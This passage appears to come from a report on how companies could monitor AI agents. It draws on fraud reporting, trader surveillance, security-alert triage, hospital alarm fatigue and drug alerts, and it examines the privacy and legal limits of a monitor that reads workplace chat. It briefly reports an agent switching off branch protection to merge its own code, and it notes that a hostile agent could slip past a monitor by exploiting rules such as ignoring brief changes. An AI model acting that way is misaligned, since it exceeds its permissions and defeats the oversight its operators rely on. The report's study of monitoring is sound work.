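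Later outcomes are more informative, but they depend on who investigates. The Dutch unit received reports of over 3 million unusual transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 suspicious. Just over half of these involved people whom investigators already had on file as suspects. The unit is unlikely to find such a match for a criminal nobody has noticed. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026) recounts that about 96% of the notices German prosecutors sent back to the country's reporting unit in 2025 concerned cases they had dropped. The German unit objects that its information often helps to investigate the underlying crime, even when the money laundering case is dropped. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has called for a consistent way to track the results of such work.

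The Dutch figures allow a rough comparison of reports with and without context. About 60% of the reports came from fixed thresholds, such as any credit card payment above €15,000, and the unit says these usually contain little context. In the other 40%, the institution suspected a crime and explained why. These explained reports supplied about 87% of the transactions declared suspicious, so each was roughly ten times as likely as a threshold report to be declared suspicious. Most of that gap probably reflects the suspicion rather than the explanation, since institutions explain only payments that already worry them. Still, the unit says the explanations give it reason to start an analysis more often.

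A company that judged its AI monitor by how many flags reviewers escalated would make much the same mistake as a regulator that counted reports, because reviewers who fear blame for a missed incident will escalate more. The company would learn more by recording what each investigation found and by treating uninvestigated flags as unknown instead of harmless.

### Reading traders' messages

The surveillance of traders is probably the closest precedent for a monitor that reads chat logs. Large banks keep their traders' emails and chats, partly because regulators require it, and search them for signs of misconduct. Some link the messages to trading records. A trader who buys a company's shares an hour before a takeover announcement may have been lucky or may have had a tip. The trade looks the same either way, but a message from the evening before could show whether the trader had a tip.

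The best-known evidence of benefit comes from investigations after the event. In the foreign exchange scandal of the early 2010s, regulators relied heavily on chat transcripts in which traders at rival banks shared confidential information about client orders. The transcripts came from the banks' own records, so having the messages had not been enough to stop the misconduct. People also disagreed about what the messages proved, and in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three traders who had taken part in one of the chat rooms.

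A tool that searches messages for suspicious words easily produces false alerts, because the same words appear in jokes, news articles and legal disclaimers. Linking messages to trades ought to remove many of these alerts, because a joke about a tip matters less if nobody traded. But it could also create new ones, since a busy trader will have sent some ambiguous message shortly before almost any trade. Banks seldom publish how many message alerts lead to any action, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

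People may also move their conversations to channels the monitor can't see. Since 2021, US regulators have fined many financial firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent through WhatsApp or personal texts. This is less of a problem for a monitor that judges agents, because a database owner who approves a deletion usually has no reason to hide it. But staff may dislike having a machine read their chats, which is a serious privacy concern in itself, and they may move even harmless approvals to private channels. The monitor would then flag more approved work because it couldn't see the approvals.

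### What security analysts know

Analysts need to know their own organization to recognize a benign trigger. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, separately from their interviews. Fifteen agreed that keeping up with changes to the network's configuration was difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert, and only one disagreed. Eighteen agreed that automated systems could not do the detection and first analysis alone. Practitioners wanted context about the business, such as working hours, as well as about the machines.

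Frequent false alerts also make people reluctant to act on real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from Target, the US retailer. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off, as security teams often do for fear that a false positive will interrupt the business.

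Giving a monitor the analysts' local knowledge may be difficult, because analysts cannot always put it into words. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly judged whether the alarm pointed to a real problem, but they rarely gave a correct justification. They may have relied on experience they could not put into words, or some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

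Either way, the result is a problem for any monitor that learns from closed cases, because even if reviewers record why they closed each flag, many of those reasons may be wrong. It would be safer to save the facts the reviewer looked up, such as the ticket number or the backup's date, since someone can check those later.

### Ranking alerts by what led to them

Some context is in the computers' own records. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that ranks security alerts by the chain of events around them. The system builds a graph of which events caused which, such as one program starting another or writing a file. It gives each event an anomaly score based on how often related events have happened before in that company. It then spreads the scores along the graph's links and combines them into one score for the alert.

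Suppose a detector flags a program for contacting an unfamiliar server. If the company's update service started the program, as it does on hundreds of machines every week, the sequence of events is ordinary and the alert goes to the bottom of the list. If an email attachment started it, and no attachment has ever done that before, the alert goes to the top, even though the contact with the server is the same.

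Hassan and colleagues tested the system on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America, where several of them worked. It consistently ranked real threats above false alarms. With a cutoff score, it would have saved analysts more than 90 hours a week and removed most of the false alarms (84% according to the abstract of *NODOZE*, 86% according to the conference's summary of *NoDoze*). The graphs it gave analysts were about a hundredth the size of those from earlier tools.

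The idea carries over well to AI agents, whose transcripts already contain much of the chain of events. A deletion that follows from the user's request should get a lower score than the same deletion after the agent has read an unfamiliar web page. But like any comparison with past behavior, the method treats common chains as safe, so the message board that OpenAI's agents used for weeks would have looked more normal every day.

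Speed also limits the method. In *Carbon Filter*, a paper from the software company Broadcom and the University of Illinois, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) object that tracing the chain can take over a minute per alert. That is too slow for a company with millions of alerts a day. The time would be manageable for an AI monitor that traced only its own flags. At a minute each, the 2,093 flags in the earlier example would take about 35 hours of computing.

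### Where the comparison breaks down

Fraudsters adapt to a bank's checks. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that criminals who discover lax checks at a retailer can commit more fraud there. Similarly, a thief who knows that the bank looks at spending habits has a reason to imitate the cardholder's. Most deviations by AI agents seem to be mistakes or shortcuts, which don't change in response to the monitor. Context that explains agents' behavior could therefore stay useful for longer than a fraud model. This would not hold if developers trained agents against the monitor, or if an agent set out to deceive it.

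Banks can also measure the possible loss from a payment, because they know its amount before they decide whether to block it. The best version of the BBVA model depended on knowing this amount. A deleted table has no such amount, so the monitor has to estimate the loss from records that may be missing or out of date. Most companies may only be able to use a rough scale, based for example on whether anyone can restore the data within a day.

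Finally, a bank can ask the customer. She knows whether she bought the shoes, and one text message is often enough to find out. An AI monitor can send messages too, but it can't count on any one person in a company to know the answer. In the deleted-table example, the user who asked for the cleanup would truthfully confirm the request, without knowing that a colleague had connected the demo to live data.

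## What do clinical alarms show about judging which alerts matter?

Hospitals have decades of experience with alerts that mostly need no response. A nurse in intensive care may hear more than a hundred alarms in a shift. Researchers have filmed how nurses respond, turned off some alarms and, less often, checked whether patients were harmed as a result.

### False, harmless and actionable alarms

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading leaves its set range or when the software detects an abnormal rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe alarms of three kinds:

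- **False.** A patient does something like brushing his teeth, the movement disturbs the electrodes, and the monitor reports ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. His heart is beating normally.
- **True but non-actionable.** For a few beats, the lower chambers of the heart set their own pace. The monitor reports this correctly, but the patient's blood pressure doesn't change and guidelines recommend no treatment.
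- **Actionable.** Ventricular tachycardia continues for more than 30 seconds and threatens the patient's life.

A false alarm corresponds to a detector error in an AI monitor. The second kind of alarm includes both benign triggers and real deviations that do too little damage to need a response.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

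Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm problems. They had seven electrical traces of each heartbeat, five more than the bedside screen showed, and often a blood pressure or oxygen trace as well. They followed written rules, such as counting an alarm for a stopped heart as false if any of the seven traces showed a beat. When two of the scientists rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

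The study found that 88.8% of the alarms it checked were false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of them, so the figure is less representative than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of the monitors' 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of these. Of the other 168, 12 reached the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. Leaving that patient out, about one alarm in 300 was actionable by this standard.

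Those 12 alarms came from six patients, three of whom had do-not-resuscitate orders. A document in the patient's chart therefore determined whether the same heart rhythm called for full resuscitation.

Other alarms persisted because nobody had set the monitor to account for facts about the patient that staff could easily have known. One patient had a long-standing irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, and nobody adjusted the limit. The monitors also had a setting for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients.

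### Do frequent alarms slow nurses down?

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. Drew and colleagues recount a widely reported death in which a patient's monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before his heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, looked for the effect in a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

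The researchers then timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
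|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as alarms accumulated. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms, but the slowest responses took much longer. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, and in both places the difference between the middle and top groups could be due to chance.

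The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. Workload could therefore have caused both more alarms and slower responses, because a nurse occupied with another patient may leave a loose sensor unfixed and take longer to answer the alarms it produces. Filming took place only during the day on weekdays. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them.

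A later study by Bonafide's team supports the view that several factors affect how quickly nurses respond to alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), these include how long the nurse has been working, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, and fatigue. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that the average response time was more than ten minutes and that under 1% of alarms were actionable.

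Some of the slowing may be sensible. If a child's last 80 alarms came from a kicking foot, the next one probably will too, and the lower chance of trouble makes an immediate visit less worthwhile under the rule p > C/L. But the potential loss is the child's life, so p has to be extremely low before waiting is safe.

The broader literature shows similar results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of them, and staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms.

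### Fitting the alarm to the patient

Boston Medical Center achieved one of the largest reductions in alarms. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes its six-week project in a cardiology unit, where low-level warnings sounded for minor changes in heart rate and stopped by themselves when the rate recovered. Nurses often let them run without addressing the cause, so the alarms soon sounded again.

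The hospital made a rule that every audible alarm required immediate action. It turned some warnings into silent messages and raised others to the highest level. It also widened the default limits, so the low heart rate alarm sounded below 45 beats a minute instead of 50. When an alarm was insignificant, the nurse had to prevent a repeat, for instance by adjusting the limits to the patient's normal heart rate with a second nurse's agreement. Staff also replaced the electrodes daily.

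Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Heart rate alarms accounted for about three quarters of the drop. Because the hospital made all its changes at once and had no comparison unit, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

ECRI reports no negative effect on safety, but the evidence is weak. Staff checked for incident reports daily during the pilot and found none. People file these reports only when they notice that something went wrong, and a missing alarm is easy to overlook. Even if every injury had produced a report, zero reports in six weeks would be compatible with a true rate of about one injury every two weeks.

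A smaller change elsewhere had less effect on the staff. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*, new default settings in an intensive care unit cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but nurses' attitudes and practices did not improve. The reduction may have been too small to notice. Boston had also changed how nurses were supposed to respond to alarms, which may have mattered as much as reducing the number of alarms.

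Another approach is to delay the alarm until the problem has lasted for some time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed the warning whenever a baby was in real trouble. Duration alone doesn't show that the short alarms were harmless.

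The case for a delay is stronger when a problem is defined partly by how long it lasts. Drew and colleagues examined 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The usual criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms ended sooner.

Delaying alerts is riskier when monitoring AI agents, because a brief deviation can do permanent damage. In the clearest severe case from Zhang's study, the agent turned off branch protection only long enough to merge its own code. A monitor that waited to see whether the protection stayed off might not have raised a flag.

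### What a high override rate proves

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results. If it finds a possible problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Doctors override most alerts, and people often cite this as proof that they are useless.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of whether alert overrides were justified. Pharmacists or doctors typically read the patients' charts and applied criteria based on clinical guidelines. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

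The table shows some of their results. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, assuming that the overrides they checked were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, intensive care, 2016–17 | 97% | 88% | 12% |
| Kidney function, intensive care, 2009–11 | 74% | 27% | 54% |
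| Drug interactions, outpatients, 2009–11 | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Drug allergies, outpatients, 2009–11 | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drugs, outpatients, 2009–11 | 29% | 82% | 5% |

The override rate is a poor guide to whether doctors were right to override an alert. Doctors overrode nearly all of the kidney alerts in the first row, mostly with good reason. They overrode a much smaller share of the interaction alerts, but wrongly overrode about half of all the interaction alerts they saw. A hospital that switched off the alerts with the highest override rates would have kept some of the least useful ones.

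Habit may explain some of the inappropriate overrides. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Forty of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode about 90% of theirs. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function, which a monitor could recognize from a series of test results.

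Accepting an alert doesn't prove it was useful. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors accepted 182 of the alerts, but only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the accepted alerts (85%) were irrelevant.

Poly and colleagues found five studies that also looked at harm, and in all five, patients had more drug injuries after inappropriate overrides. The reviewers' judgments were therefore related to actual harm, although doctors may also make worse decisions about patients who are already more likely to be injured.

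### Learning from overrides

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at an Alabama hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest involved related drugs.

In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before. This suggests that the system could use the patient's history to suppress alerts for drugs the patient has already tolerated. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts this way, but they did not test whether that would be safe.

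The 52% are alerts for patients who received the drug again after someone had recorded the allergy. For the other 18%, the records show only doses given before that point, and one of those may have revealed the allergy. Even in the first group, a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't show that the patient tolerated it. Similarly, a record that an AI agent has deleted a table six times doesn't show that the deletions were harmless.

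The doctors' decisions contained almost no information about which alerts mattered. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of it, and 98.5% when the alert was for a potentially life-threatening reaction. A filter trained on these decisions would learn to suppress nearly every alert. The doctors' stated reasons were little more informative. The most common was that they would take precautions, but doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

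### Drug alerts that use more of the record

Some newer alerts combine several facts before interrupting anyone. *Application of digital and intelligent intervention in medication errors of metformin* describes one for metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous around certain scans if the patient's kidneys are weak. The alert appears only if the patient has orders for both the drug and the scan and has abnormal kidney results. Each fact is routine by itself, but the combination needs attention.

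The best evidence that selective alerts change decisions comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about drug combinations high-risk for intensive care patients. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to the 9,887 patients fell by 12% to 14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they gave.

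This is stronger evidence than a falling alarm count, because the trial measured what doctors gave their patients. But the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of removing weak alerts, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. In the other four, it compared selective alerts with none. The main outcome was also the number of dangerous drug combinations, most of which do not injure anyone.

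### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent tests, including a well-known one from 2021, found that the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

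A common measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was a likely weakness, because a patient's score could rise when a doctor already suspected an infection and no longer needed the warning.

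Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets hospitals adjust it to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
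| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better everywhere, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get a very different number of alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share of correct alerts remained low.

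Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new model came into use.

The study did not test whether the model saves lives. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial in an emergency department, which sent sepsis warnings to both doctors and pharmacists and reported faster antibiotic treatment. The result of such a trial depends on the score, who receives the alert, and what they can do about it.

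### AI that filters the alerts

Evidence on AI filters is still weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, finds that suppressing alerts with machine learning has looked feasible in single-hospital studies. The method learns how each prescriber responds to alerts, which is worrying given the Alabama results.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel has reported much better results for a commercial system called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older, rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions.

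The last figure, an eightfold increase, could refer to the total number of changed prescriptions or to the rate per alert. Suppose the old system raised 10,000 alerts, which led doctors to change 500 prescriptions, and the new one raises 100. If the total rose eightfold, doctors would now change 4,000 prescriptions, which would require an average of 40 changes per alert. If the rate rose eightfold, doctors would respond to 40% of alerts instead of 5%, and the number of changes would fall from 500 to 40. The system would be far less annoying, but whether patients were safer would depend on how many of the 460 lost changes had mattered.

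The evidence for vital-sign filters has a similar gap. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports that filters based on the size and duration of a change cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to five. The study could not show whether the remaining alerts still identified the patients who were getting worse.

### From patients to agents

The hospital evidence gives a company good reason to limit how many flags its reviewers receive, even if the filter loses a few serious cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, the context check reduced 2,093 flags to about 290 and kept about 90 of the 95 serious ones. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the serious cases in the short list but only 80% in the long one. They catch 81 cases with the check and 76 without it. Reviewers catch more serious cases with the check whenever the longer list would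 make them miss more than about 5% of the cases they would otherwise recognize. The nursing studies cannot show whether the real effect is that large, because they measured delays rather than missed emergencies.

Fewer flags will not help much if the response to each one is poor. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites an analysis of heart monitor incidents in which nearly every case of severe harm or death involved a failure by people or procedures rather than equipment. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had a correct alert and had investigated it, so a system that sent fewer alerts might have changed nothing.

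A company also needs a way to find the harm its filter misses. Hospitals record a cardiac arrest whether or not an alarm sounded, but much of the harm an agent does may go unnoticed, as the false police tip did for 72 days. The company would therefore have to review a sample of the flags its filter dismissed.

The comparison with hospitals also fails because an agent or an attacker, unlike a patient's heart, might try to mislead the monitor. A hostile agent could avoid attention by exploiting a rule that is safe for patients, such as ignoring brief changes.

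A nurse can also check an alarm by looking at the patient. This is often enough to tell a loose electrode from a stopped heart, and it doesn't depend on the monitor being right. Someone reviewing an alert about a deleted database table has no equally quick check, and may need to look at a backup, a configuration file and a colleague's messages to learn whether the deletion is a real problem.

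## What privacy is lost when a monitor reads chat logs?

Suppose the owner of the deleted table had written to a colleague that morning: "Fine to drop the old customer table. I'm at the hospital with my son until four, so ask Priya if anything breaks." The monitor needs the first sentence, which is the approval, but in finding it the monitor also reads about the son's hospital visit.

Workplace chat mixes routine work with private and confidential matters. People explain absences, complain about managers, report harassment, organize unions and forward advice from the company's lawyers. They also discuss patients, customers and job applicants, who may not know that the chat exists. Some messages reveal more than they state, such as a regular request to leave early on Fridays, which may indicate someone's religion.

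Companies already have to control who sees some of the material in chat logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as examples. In the United States, a company can lose the right to keep its lawyers' advice out of court if the advice circulates too widely, so sending a dozen engineers an alert that quotes a lawyer's message could put that right at risk.

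### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information travels in ways that fit the setting in which it was shared, not on whether it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

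Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. In the hospital message, the owner tells a colleague about her son's health so that the colleague knows whom to ask for help. When a monitor reads the message, the recipient changes, and so do the terms, because the owner did not share this information so that someone could audit an agent. This new flow can violate the norms of the setting even if the company owns the chat system and thirty people were in the channel.

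The approval in the same message is different because people give approvals so that others can rely on them, and checking whether one exists fits that purpose fairly well. The theory therefore supports a narrower limit than a ban on monitors reading chat. But the monitor has to open the whole message to get the part it may reasonably see.

Nissenbaum allows new flows of information that break old norms if they serve the purposes of the setting and people's wider interests better than the old ones did. Protecting customers' records might justify passing on the approval, but it is hard to see what would justify passing on the news about the son.

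Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued in 2005 that people lose no privacy when only an intelligence agency's computer reads their messages. He reasoned that the computer can sift through messages so that people see only the few that matter. This argument has some force for software that discards what it reads, but less for a monitor that writes alerts, keeps notes and can get somebody into trouble.

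A second objection is that workplace norms are unclear and employers can change them. Many employees know that an administrator could read their messages. A company could also announce that it reads everything and wait until people expect it. Nissenbaum's test of purposes and interests is meant to prevent this, but employers and staff may disagree about those too. The theory is better at identifying what a monitor changes than at deciding whether the change is acceptable.

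### From watching agents to watching staff

A monitor that judges agents also collects evidence about people. If it concludes that a deletion was unauthorized, it has often also concluded that a particular employee ordered it without the authority to do so. A manager might then ask which employees do this most often, and the monitor's existing access would be enough to find out.

Some executives already use AI to ask broader questions. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* describes how Benioff uses Slackbot, an AI assistant in Salesforce's chat service. His example questions include what his top five deals are and what his employees are upset about. Large American employers including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks have used a company called Aware to analyze staff messages. Both examples show that employers want answers that a tool for watching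 AI agents could give, though neither began as such a tool.

The monitor can also spread private facts by accident. An alert about the deleted table might explain that the owner approved the deletion while she was at the hospital for her son's treatment. She mentioned this in a message to one colleague, who would soon have forgotten it, but the alert goes to several engineers and stays in a case log for years.

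Attackers also want chat logs. In 2024, a man in California tricked a Disney employee into installing malware disguised as a program for making AI art. He then used the employee's account to download about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Slack channels. A monitor's account might reach more channels than that employee's did, and if the monitor keeps its own searchable copy of the chat, the company has two copies to protect.

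### Do people write differently when a monitor is reading?

Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that AI surveillance has a "chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". This is expert opinion, and there are few direct measurements of what people stop writing in workplace chat, but related evidence mostly supports her view.

The broadest review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined many earlier studies and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Monitoring of any form was associated with somewhat more stress, although workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. These studies concerned employers measuring their workers. Staff might mind a monitor less if it checks only on agents and they believe this.

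Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a phone factory in China where managers' full view of the open floor gave them a less accurate picture of the work. Workers had invented faster methods but hid them by following the official procedure whenever somebody was looking. When Bernstein arranged for a curtain around some production lines, those lines produced more.

In a study outside the workplace, Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the US government. This suggests that people can change even their lawful, private reading when they think someone is watching. But the study covered only one dramatic news event, and the drop may have other explanations.

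For a monitor, a move to private channels makes a missing approval weaker evidence, just as patchy ticketing does. If the share of informal approvals it can search falls from 90% to 50%, finding none multiplies the odds that nobody gave one by only 2 instead of 10. The company may respond to the extra flags by giving the monitor access to still more messages. (Banks' surveillance of traders has faced the same problem.)

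### What the law allows

The leading European case was about chat messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu worked for a Romanian company and had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at its request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied any personal use, the company produced a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and then fired him.

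In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judgment does not forbid monitoring, but it tells national courts to consider whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand, how much it read and how many people saw the results, what reasons it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, how it used what it found, and what safeguards the employee had. A monitor that searches one conversation about one deletion would do much better on these points than one that reads everything in case it is useful later.

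The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leads to a similar result. An employer usually cannot rely on employees' consent, because employees are seldom free to refuse. It can rely on its legitimate interests, but only for processing that is necessary. Reading a team's messages is hard to call necessary if the ticket system has the answer or the monitor could ask the table's owner. The law also requires a written impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, and European regulators' guidelines give the systematic monitoring of employees as an example.

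Sensitive data may be the bigger legal obstacle. The GDPR prohibits processing data on health, union membership, religion and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies, and the list does not include an employer's legitimate interests. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. A monitor that copies every channel will collect such items. Its operator would need an exception, perhaps from national employment law, and many would struggle to find one.

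The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR. In its guidance on monitoring workers, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks employers to define their purpose, choose the least intrusive means of achieving it and tell workers about the monitoring in terms they can understand. It recommends an impact assessment even where the law doesn't require one.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems partly by their purpose. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover inferring from the text of a message that someone is angry. The Act also treats AI as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign competent people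 to oversee it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

A monitor meant only for judging AI agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category. If the company began using it to evaluate staff, for example by having a manager ask it about an employee's work, it could fall inside that category, and the company might take on the heavier legal duties of a system's provider as well as those of a user.

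American law gives private employers much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and accessing stored ones, but it has exceptions for consent and for the provider of the communication service, and one of these usually covers messages on an employer's own systems. A few states, including New York, require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees some rights over the personal data their employer holds. Federal labor law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay or organize a union, so an employer that uses a monitor to watch for organizing may break the law. In most of the country, though, companies set their own limits on a monitor that reads chat.

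### Designs that expose less

Asking the owner whether she approved a deletion is often the least intrusive way to find out. She can answer without revealing anything about her son. But she may be asleep or at the hospital when the monitor needs an answer, and a month later she may not remember exactly what she meant. Several other designs search the messages but limit what the monitor or its users see.

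One way to limit the loss of privacy is to put a separate service between the monitor and the chat. The monitor might ask whether, before 2 p.m., the owner approved deleting this table, and the service answers yes, no or unclear. The monitor never sees the message, so it cannot repeat anything private in an alert, but it also cannot judge how good the evidence is. "Fine to drop the old customer table" might produce a yes even though there are two old customer tables. The monitor will also miss a later message saying "hold off" unless someone has set it to ask about withdrawals. The service still has to read the chat, and the company has to restrict the monitor's questions too, because with unlimited questions it could learn a great deal one answer at a time.

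In another design, the monitor opens the chat only after a flag. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each send 50 messages a day, or two million in a month with 20 working days. That month, its agents run the 100,000 sessions from the earlier example, which produce 2,093 flags. If the monitor runs a search for each flag and reads the 40 messages it returns, it reads about 84,000 messages, or 4% of the total. If it checks tickets first and can resolve three quarters of the flags that way, it reads about 1%.

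A monitor that reads chat only when an action looks suspicious will miss any violation that looks routine without the chat, such as deleting logs that the lawyers had asked staff to keep. If it checks tickets first, it will also stop at a valid ticket and miss the message that withdrew the approval. A company could have the monitor search the chat for deletions that can't be undone, even when the ticket looks fine.

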